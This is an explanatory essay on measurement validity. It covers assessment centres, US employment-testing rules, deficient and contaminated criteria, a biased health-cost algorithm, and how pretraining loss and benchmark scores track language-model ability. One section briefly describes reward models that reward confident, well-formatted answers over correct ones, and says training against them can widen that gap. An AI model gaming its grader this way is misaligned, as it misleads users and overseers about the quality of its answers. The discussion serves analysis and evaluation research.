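The designers of assessment centres expected ratings of dimensions such as leadership and planning to reflect lasting skills that a candidate brings to every exercise. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of attributes and methods is well suited to testing this claim, with dimensions as the attributes and exercises as the methods. If the claim is right, candidates' leadership ratings in the group discussion should correlate with their leadership ratings in the in-basket, and more strongly than with their planning ratings in the same discussion.

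Neidig, Martin and Yates were the first to compare assessment center ratings across dimensions and exercises, in 1979. They found moderate agreement between ratings of the same dimension in different exercises, but little sign that assessors were distinguishing one dimension from another. Most of the later studies that Russell and Kuhnert review found only limited evidence that ratings agreed across exercises or that assessors distinguished the dimensions. Lievens (2002), in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, writes that scores on different dimensions usually correlate highly within an exercise, while scores on the same dimension correlate weakly across exercises.

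A candidate might get 5 for leadership, 5 for planning and 4 for judgment in the group discussion, then 2, 2 and 3 in the in-basket. The average is 3.5 on every dimension, so a report arranged by dimension would make the candidate look middling throughout, even though they did very well in the discussion and poorly with the paperwork.

For a long time most researchers blamed the assessors, who have to watch several people, remember what they did and sort it under many headings. Shorter lists of dimensions and checklists of behaviour do generally improve the ratings. But some carefully designed centres still produced the same pattern, which suggests that candidates may behave differently from one exercise to the next. Lievens tested both ideas by showing videotapes of four candidates to 26 psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students. The candidates differed in how consistently they behaved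 across exercises and in how much their performance varied between dimensions. Only one candidate's ratings gave good evidence of measuring the dimensions, and only when psychologists or managers did the rating. Lievens concluded that poor design and unreliable assessors both contribute, but emphasised candidates' inconsistency.

Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, argues that assessors are fairly accurate, and that they give a candidate different leadership ratings in different exercises because the candidate leads well in some and badly in others. Earlier work by Lance and colleagues supports this. It found that candidates' standing on an exercise correlated with outside measures such as cognitive ability, which would be surprising if that standing reflected only assessors' bias. Lance treats the exercise effect, which Campbell and Fiske would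 have attributed to method, as real information about how people handle particular tasks. He recommends that centres rate candidates on each task instead of on dimensions such as leadership.

In their 2008 reply, Winfred Arthur, Eric Day and David Woehr argued instead that the typical centre had never established what its dimensions measured. Designers had picked impressive labels without the development work expected for any other test, so a weak dimension effect might only show that these particular dimensions were badly made. They wanted centres to do that work before anyone compared the influence of dimensions and exercises. They also objected to judging dimensions by the ratings assessors give after a single exercise.

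Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, questioned the statistical case for exercises over dimensions. In a simulation by Lance and colleagues (2007), a model with exercises and one general performance factor often fitted the data even when it was false, while a model with separate dimensions often failed even when it was true. The exercise model's good fit was therefore weak evidence against dimensions.

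Hoffman and colleagues instead grouped similar dimensions, such as analysis and judgment, into a few broad ones. A combination of broad dimensions, exercises and general performance best explained four sets of ratings, and the broad dimensions helped to predict managers' effectiveness and success beyond what the other two could. This is good evidence against dropping dimensions altogether, but it gives much less support to the long lists of narrow dimensions that many centres use, because the method treats those dimensions as overlapping signs of something broader. Russell and Kuhnert had noted that analyses of final ratings tend to find only two to four factors, usually including problem solving and interpersonal skill. The balance between dimensions and exercises also varied widely from one centre to another, so a designer can't assume that a given centre measures even the broad dimensions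 well.

### Why the overall rating might predict anyway

If the dimensions are in doubt, something else may explain why overall ratings predict careers. Richard Klimoski and Mary Brickner proposed five possible explanations in *Why Do Assessment Centers Work?* (1987). The most awkward is that companies use the ratings to decide whom to promote, so the ratings help cause the promotions they predict. A subtler version is that assessors and senior managers share the same idea of a good manager, and both reward people who fit it. Candidates who do well might also gain confidence or get better assignments, and so live up to their ratings. Assessors may also notice how well people have performed so far, which is a good guide to later performance. Finally, the exercises may work as an intelligence test, but a more expensive one than usual.

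Gaugler and colleagues found no reliable difference in prediction between studies where the results could have influenced the outcome measure and studies where they could not. Giving candidates feedback made no difference either. These findings count somewhat against the explanations that results influence the outcome directly or boost candidates' confidence, though the studies compared also differed in other ways. The evidence that assessors and bosses share a picture of the good manager is mixed. Centres predicted ratings of potential best, which supports the idea, but psychologists predicted better than managers when acting as assessors, which counts against it. Intelligence very likely plays some part, since it is related to performance in both in-baskets and leaderless discussions.

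Employers have practical reasons to care which explanation is right. If centres mostly measure intelligence, a written test would serve the same purpose for much less money. If they mostly identify people whom current bosses like, the 0.70 in the calculation is a gain in bosses' approval, which may not match the quality of the work. If success at the centre brings better assignments, giving those assignments to other employees might help them just as much.

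### Hiring people and advising them

An employer can leave much of this unresolved when hiring. The employer needs to know whether the overall rating forecasts an outcome they have good reason to want, among applicants like the present ones, and whether it does so better than a cheaper method. The dispute over dimensions affects how to design the next centre, but it doesn't make the existing centre's forecasts less accurate. An employer who stopped using a centre with a well-tested correlation of 0.37 because its leadership ratings were incoherent would probably hire worse managers.

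Many companies also use assessment centres to develop their staff. Participants receive detailed feedback on their strengths and weaknesses on each dimension, so Lievens points out that it is critical for the dimensions to be valid indicators of managerial abilities. Suppose a company tells a candidate who did badly on the in-basket to work on leadership. The candidate takes a leadership course, which may well teach them to run meetings, something they already do well. On Lance's view, the company should have told the candidate that they handled the paperwork badly and suggested practising that kind of task. Hoffman and colleagues' results would support somewhat broader advice, for instance to work on problem solving, if the company had checked that its own ratings measure that skill.

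Even a valid leadership rating would not be enough to justify the advice, because the company is also assuming that training can improve leadership and that better leadership will make the candidate a better manager. The correlation between ratings and later performance comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's skill changes. Schools made a similar unsupported inference when they took a readiness test's forecasts as a reason to hold children back from kindergarten. To support the advice, the company would need to train some of its managers and compare their later work with that of similar untrained managers.

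### How US testing guidelines treat the evidence

American employers have had legal reasons to care about these distinctions since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by four federal agencies and published in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out how an employer could defend a test.

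The Guidelines require a validity study only when a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group defined by race, sex or ethnicity. Agencies generally treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants falls below that threshold, since 30/50 is 0.6. The employer can then offer evidence of validity based on a criterion, on the content of the test or on a construct.

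To provide criterion evidence, the employer has to show that scores are related to important parts of the job. The criteria can include output, errors, absence, length of service and carefully developed supervisors' ratings. Test scores must not influence the judgments used as the criterion, which would rule out the most awkward of Klimoski and Brickner's explanations. The relationship should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level, but there is no minimum correlation. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 with 55 people, a typical number for an assessment-centre study, but only about 0.06 with 1,000. The agencies therefore look closely at low correlations from large samples when the test has a large adverse impact.

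An employer who justifies a test by saying that it measures a construct, such as leadership, must name and define the construct, show that the test is related to it, and show that the construct is related to important work behaviour. The last step normally requires a criterion study, either of the job in question or of a sufficiently similar one elsewhere. An employer who already has a good criterion study doesn't have to say what the test measures. The agencies explained their caution about constructs by noting that in 1978 there was little research on applying construct validation to employment.

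However, showing that a test predicts job performance is not a complete defence. A test can predict well overall and still underestimate one group, so large employers should, where feasible, check whether any group scores lower without performing worse on the job. They should also look for an alternative test that is about equally valid and has less adverse impact.

Content evidence is easier to collect because it requires the test to be a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. But the Guidelines do not allow employers to rely on content alone for traits such as intelligence, judgment or leadership. This caused trouble for assessment centres, which rate people on dimensions with those names. According to Russell and Kuhnert, William Byham treated the dimensions as skills and abilities in 1970 but presented them in 1980 as descriptions for classifying behaviour.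 Official answers to questions about the Guidelines left room for this approach if assessors were in fact rating observable work. Some practitioners concluded that the dimensions involved no constructs. Russell and Kuhnert reply that, if so, assessors could sort behaviour just as well into categories numbered 1 to 10. Assessors rely on what "leadership" means when they decide which behaviour belongs under it.

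The legal position is now changing. A Justice Department opinion from June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional and that the present rules on validation studies are unlawful. Under this opinion, aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. This is far less demanding than having to show a significant correlation with job performance, let alone provide evidence about a construct.

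According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment law, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in a final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statute would not change, so workers could still sue over a test with a disparate impact, and the employer would still have to prove that the test was related to the job. Courts might still use the old validation principles to judge that proof.

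## When the outcome used to check a signal is itself a doubtful measure

Suppose the company with the crossword quiz counts a request as resolved when the customer closes the chat without asking for a person. Some of those customers got what they needed, but others gave up or left believing a wrong answer. If chatbots with high quiz scores resolve more requests in this sense, the quiz predicts how chats end. The company still has to show that chats ending this way are good for customers.

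Personnel psychologists call this the criterion problem. In 1949 Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of selecting or training people. Nobody can record that goal, so testers check their tests against something they can record. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a review of research on American military jobs, says the value of such a check depends on how closely the recorded measure matches the goal.

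### Deficient and contaminated criteria

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the American society for industrial psychologists, lists faults in criteria that Brogden and Taylor identified in 1950. The two most relevant here are deficiency, where a criterion leaves out part of what matters, and contamination, where it includes something irrelevant.

Supervisors' ratings, the most widely used criterion in industrial research, usually have both faults. Supervisors tend to give one overall impression however detailed the form is, so the ratings leave out much of what a worker does well or badly. Supervisors also favour people they like or expected to do well. A supervisor who knows that someone got a top score on the selection test may rate that person higher because of it, which makes the test appear to predict performance.

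The military research shows how weakly two measures of job performance can agree. The Army had soldiers in nine occupations carry out job tasks and scored how well they did. These hands-on scores correlated only 0.18 to 0.28 with ratings of the soldiers' job performance, and 0.35 to 0.57 with written tests of job knowledge. The ratings may have captured something the hands-on tests missed, such as effort, leadership or discipline, so the low correlations don't show which measure was at fault.

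A test's predictive validity can change with how the outcome is scored, even if the test stays the same. For Marine riflemen, a general aptitude score correlated 0.51 with a land navigation task but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. The Marine Corps combined these and other tasks into one performance score, using weights chosen by job experts. Shifting weight from shooting to navigation would have made the aptitude test look more predictive.

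The test and the criterion can also share a fault. The armed forces' aptitude battery and the job-knowledge tests used to check it were both written. People who are good at written questions tend to do well on both, which raises the correlation between them even if the job involves little reading. The National Research Council warned that such a correlation may be spurious.

The usual statistical correction for error in supervisors' ratings doesn't remove biases that supervisors share. It relies on how well two supervisors agree, and *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) recommends using agreement figures for the particular job. But two supervisors who both favour likeable people will agree, and the correction counts their shared bias as accuracy. The 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, which lowered the estimates for mental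 ability tests and assessment centres, used supervisors' ratings as its only criterion. *E pluribus unum* criticises this choice and recommends considering job knowledge and work samples as well.

### What two correlations leave open

Suppose a signal correlates 0.6 with a recorded outcome, and the recorded outcome correlates 0.5 with the true one. The signal's correlation with the true outcome could then be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99, so we can't infer it by multiplying the two correlations to get 0.30.

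To see why, put all three quantities on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal is then 0.6 times the recorded outcome plus a leftover part that the recorded outcome doesn't account for. This leftover part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.80. The true outcome is likewise 0.5 times the recorded outcome plus a leftover part with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87. If the two leftover parts have a correlation of c with each other, then:

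correlation of signal with true outcome = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.87 × c = 0.30 + 0.69c

The two known correlations put no limit on c, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Writing a for the signal's correlation with the recorded outcome and b for the recorded outcome's correlation with the true one, the limits are:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The signal is certain to correlate positively with the true outcome only if a² + b² is greater than 1. When a is 0.6, b has to be above 0.8.

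| Recorded outcome's correlation with the true outcome | Lowest possible correlation of signal with true outcome | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice, because they require the leftover parts to match perfectly. A correlation of zero is much easier to get. Suppose customers' satisfaction ratings correlate 0.5 with whether the chatbot solved their problem, and everything else in the ratings comes from how friendly it was, which is unrelated to solving problems. A signal that responds only to friendliness, and correlates 0.69 with it, will correlate 0.6 with satisfaction and 0 with solved problems.

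If a hiring test correlates 0.40 with supervisors' ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.28 with hands-on performance (the Army's best figure), the test's correlation with hands-on performance could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.99. It would be 0.11 if the variation in test scores that ratings don't predict is unrelated to the variation in hands-on performance that they don't predict. In that case, hiring the top 10% of applicants by test score would raise average hands-on performance by about 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for ratings.

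The best way to narrow the range is to record a better outcome for some cases. The company could phone a sample of each chatbot's customers a week later, ask whether their problem was solved, and compare the answers directly with the quiz scores.

### An algorithm that predicted cost and was used to measure need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the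 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software used a year of insurance claims, without any information on race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An evaluator who compared predictions with costs would have found little sign of bias. This was the normal way to evaluate such software, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to measure the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

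In the medical records, however, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care, and that distrust and doctors' biases also contributed. Untreated illness costs little, so cost was a deficient measure of need. It was also a contaminated measure because it reflects access to care, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed either problem.

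To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. This made a modest difference to accuracy. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all actual costs, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% when the algorithm predicted active chronic conditions, and all the new algorithms did reasonably well at predicting one another's outcomes. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled, from 14.1% under the cost algorithm to 26.7% under the chronic-conditions algorithm.

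A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since patients usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the count would understate the gap. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed Black patients to be sicker at a given risk score, with more severe diabetes and hypertension. But none of these outcomes measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. The hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

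### Coston's test for an unintended outcome

The researchers found the problem because they had detailed medical records and thought to compare them with the scores. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for the same kind of mistake. It asks whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than one it should not be predicting. Coston's main example is an algorithm that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The test works as follows:

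1. The analyst chooses some permissible outcomes, here first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and an impermissible one, such as race.
2. On data set aside for this purpose, the analyst converts the algorithm's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. This step, called calibration, gives the scores a fair chance to predict each outcome, including those the algorithm was not trained on.
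3. On new data, the analyst calculates the loss for each student and outcome, for example with the same formula as pretraining loss.
4. The analyst ranks the four losses for each student, with rank 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the ranks of the impermissible outcome.
5. The analyst shuffles each student's losses among the outcomes many times. The algorithm passes if the real average rank is worse than nearly all the shuffled ones.

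If there is only one permissible outcome, the analyst tests the differences between the two losses instead. An analyst who tests several algorithms or impermissible outcomes needs stricter thresholds, since one might pass by luck. Failing the test is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

The law school algorithm passed the test for gender but failed it for race. Race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students. An alternative algorithm, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

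Calibration creates a difficulty that Coston's account doesn't resolve. About 93% of the students in the data were white. If the algorithm's scores were pure noise, calibration would give every student a 0.93 probability of being white, and the loss for each white student would be only 0.07. It would also give every student a 0.5 probability of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore seem better predicted than first-year grades for 93% of students, although the scores contained no information about either. The same effect could help an algorithm pass when the impermissible attribute is evenly split and the permissible outcome is very common.

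Better evidence against the original algorithm comes from its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each group is. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The evidence against the alternative algorithm is weaker, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes. The test would be more convincing if it compared each loss with the loss from predicting the average probability for everyone.

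Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. COMPAS narrowly failed the same test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that passing would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime, since many crimes go undetected and police arrest some groups more readily than others.

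The test therefore depends on someone choosing sensible outcomes. An analyst could have used it on the hospital software by making high cost the impermissible outcome and serious illness the permissible one, but only if they already suspected that the two did not always occur together.

### How data scientists choose what to predict

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose an outcome to predict. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily the model could transfer to another institution. They were often flexible about validity, especially when they thought little was at stake. Several had fixed cutoffs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead.

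When predictions are poor, people have a reason to change the outcome. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was easier partly because its definition overlapped with the biomarkers already in the model. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

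Other interviewees checked their outcomes carefully. One wanted to measure reading ability but had proper test scores from only a few schools, so they trained a model to predict those scores from pupils' work on an early software lesson, checked it where scores existed, and used it elsewhere. Another abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease despite its good accuracy, because only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had test results, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

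Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews don't show how common these practices are. But the practices can make a high AUROC weak evidence that a model works well. If a team tries several outcomes and keeps the one it can predict best, some of the model's apparent success comes from the choice of outcome. The researchers suggest that teams set minimum standards for validity as well as prediction before they start.

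### Human approval and model grades

In AI training, the criterion is often approval. Developers may check a reward model by how well it predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and they may judge a new chatbot by how often people prefer it to the old one. If people can't tell whether a long proof is correct, their approval is a deficient measure of correctness. If they like confident or well-formatted answers, it is also contaminated. A reward model that responds to confidence and formatting could then predict approval well but measure correctness poorly, just as the friendliness signal predicted satisfaction. Training against such a reward model can widen the gap between approval and correctness. When a signal is meant to detect deception, researchers often have no agreed record of which answers were deceptive.

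Developers increasingly have another model grade answers instead of a person. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Of these, 26 did not include a measure of agreement between graders that corrected for chance. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban selected the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

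Caban points out that graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they all see the same distorted evidence. Many agent tests use a model to play the customer, and in one experiment Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played that role. Automatic checks can fail too. In another test Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

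Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, simulated users and grading to get an upper limit on the whole evaluation's validity. If these are 70%, 80% and 75% valid, the limit would be 42%. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and warns that it can be too optimistic when the stages share biases. If the figures are correlations, the product is not an upper limit, because the true value can be higher or lower.

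Shared biases are a particular concern when similar models write and grade the answers, because both may favour the same style. The armed forces' written aptitude tests and written job tests similarly both favoured people who were good with written questions. Developers could look for shared biases with a version of Coston's test, for example by asking whether a reward model predicts expert-checked correctness better than it predicts length. They would need expert checks for at least a sample of answers, which would also let them measure the reward model's accuracy directly.

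### When a predictive defence needs a valid criterion

Some recorded outcomes matter in themselves. An insurer planning next year's budget wants to know what patients will cost, and for that purpose the hospital software's record of predicting cost was good evidence. The hospital used the same predictions to find the patients with the greatest need, so unlike the insurer, it had to decide whether cost measures illness. People can defend a signal by its predictions alone, without addressing construct validity, only when the recorded outcome is the one they care about. Otherwise they also need evidence that the outcome measures what it stands for, even if nobody interprets the signal itself.

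How much evidence a signal needs depends on the faults in the criterion, the recorded outcome used to check it. Random error in the criterion usually makes a signal look worse than it is, so a signal that predicts well despite the error is probably better than it seems. Faults that the signal and the criterion share are far more dangerous, because they make a bad signal look good. The National Research Council concluded that judging this risk requires understanding what both the test and the criterion measure. Someone who defends a signal by its predictions alone therefore sometimes has to ask what it responds to.

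Developers can often make do with a partial answer. If the quiz predicts closed chats, customers' reports a week later and fewer repeat complaints, a single shared fault is unlikely to explain all three. Each of these outcomes could be doubted, as Cronbach and Meehl found with the psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity, but some outcomes are hardly ever disputed, such as a computer's check that a formal proof is correct. Developers have no comparable check for whether an answer was honest or helpful, so when a signal meant to measure those qualities correlates highly with approval, they still have much more to establish.

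## Pretraining loss and benchmark scores as measures of ability

Developers judge a language model's ability mainly by its pretraining loss and its benchmark scores. Loss is the model's average error in predicting text. Models with lower loss have generally been better at a wide range of tasks, but nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 which tasks a model can do. A benchmark is named after a specific ability, such as "mathematical reasoning", but its creators often have little evidence that it measures that ability. Relying on loss is much like hiring by an assessment centre's overall rating, whereas taking a benchmark's name at face value is more like sending a candidate on a leadership course because of a low leadership rating.

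### Calculating the loss

For a text of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the formula is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and predicts the other three tokens in turn, assigning a probability of 0.2 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 4.6 equally likely tokens.

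Because loss is an average over many tokens, very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. Suppose that 10 tokens in every 1,000 are the results of hard calculations, and that a new model raises its probability for each of them from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by 10 × ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.022. Another model could lower its loss by the same amount by making each of the other 990 tokens about 2% more probable, perhaps by predicting punctuation better, without improving at the calculations.

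### Why loss still forecasts ability after years of training against it

A measure often stops tracking what people care about once they start optimising it. Developers have been trying to lower loss for years, and it has remained more reliable than most measures, partly because its formula is hard to game. Suppose "Paris" follows a certain phrase 80% of the time and "Lyon" the other 20%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 will have an average loss of 0.50 on that word. If it gave "Paris" 0.99, its average loss would rise to 0.93, because its loss would be very high whenever the word was "Lyon". If it gave both words 0.5, the average would be 0.69. No probabilities give a lower average loss than the true frequencies, so the model can improve further only by using earlier text to help tell the two cases apart.

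Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text includes political arguments and mathematical reasoning, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling what these kinds of thinking produce. To predict the last line of a calculation, a model has to do the calculation or find a shortcut that works as well on that kind of text. The team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 explained the same idea in terms of compression, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. A program can use a model's probabilities to encode text, using one bit for a token with a probability of 1/2 and three bits for a token with a probability of 1/8. A model with lower loss therefore lets the program store the same text in less space, and it can do this for new text only if it has found regularities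 that hold there.

This argument works only if the text is new to the model. A model that had memorised its training text could have a loss near zero on it and still be useless elsewhere. Developers therefore measure loss on held-out text, for the same reason that Hathaway and McKinley tried their depression scale on new patients. However carefully developers keep that text out of training, loss on it may be a poor guide to medical ability if it contains nothing about medicine. Held-out loss can also become less reliable if developers compare hundreds of designs on the same passages and keep whichever does best.

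These arguments give reasons to expect lower loss to go with more ability of some kind, but developers have to learn from past models how much ability a given reduction in loss brings.

### OpenAI's record and its proposal for common limits

OpenAI published loss figures for its own models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later training through reward. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 by the time major mathematical results appeared. This means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

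Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

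A benchmark covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test, but developers can take a falling loss as a sign to look for new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. The loss gives little indication of which abilities to look for, though. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a good objection to using loss to plan for a specific danger. A government that wants to know when models will be able to break into a power grid would have to test for that ability, because it can't find the answer in the loss curve.

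### METR's analysis and the objections to it

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had been falling (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). It took the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase, and fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

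Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. According to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November 2026. At the recent rate of decline, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68.

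The recent rate is less certain than a ratio of 7.1 suggests. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. There are only 13 models, however many tokens each one predicted, and the newer line is fitted to the few released after February. thezvi adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text, and that the chart may not account for the new tokenizer the company adopted with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

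In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) accepts the measurements but attributes the bend to OpenAI's history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once in a model of about March 2026. On this account, much of the steep fall is catching up and shouldn't be projected forwards. This fits the earlier flat stretch, since GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years before. Anthropic's record offers some support too. Techkoll explains that METR found Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. This doesn't prove that the fast rate will end, but it is a good reason not to treat the 0.156 as a settled rate.

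### Models with the same loss and different abilities

If loss forecasts ability, a sharp bend in loss should be followed by a bend in measures of what models can do. METR expected something like this but didn't find it in either its own index or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single number.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to OpenAI in December by explaining how loss and ability can diverge. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to teach a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts, use Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

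| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Since lower loss is better, loss should have a strong negative correlation with the index if it is a useful predictor. Among the first four models, the correlation is practically zero, at 0.08. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra changes it to −0.88. The first four models are Kaplan's examples of a failure, so they are not a fair sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if loss reflected large differences in pretraining and nothing that happens afterwards. A safety limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

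Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Across seven models from 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 as the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, a correlation of −0.95. But both improved steadily over the same few months, so anything else that grew at Anthropic during that time, such as the number of employees, would also correlate highly with the index.

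In a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers suggested an ability that loss might not measure. According to Techkoll's summary of their hypothesis, models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write. A model that works through a problem at length can notice a mistake and try another approach. Reinforcement learning can make it much better at this without making it much better at predicting somebody else's text. The improvement would show up in benchmarks that let models write as much as they like, but not in loss.

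The timing of the changes fits this idea. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI became about twice as fast in 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in 2024. However, the research group Epoch AI looked for the speed-up in four metrics and found no sign of it in one, built from a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

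Loss is therefore most useful to a developer comparing base models that will all go through the same later training, and much less useful for comparing finished models that were trained differently.

### Whether the same loss means the same thing elsewhere

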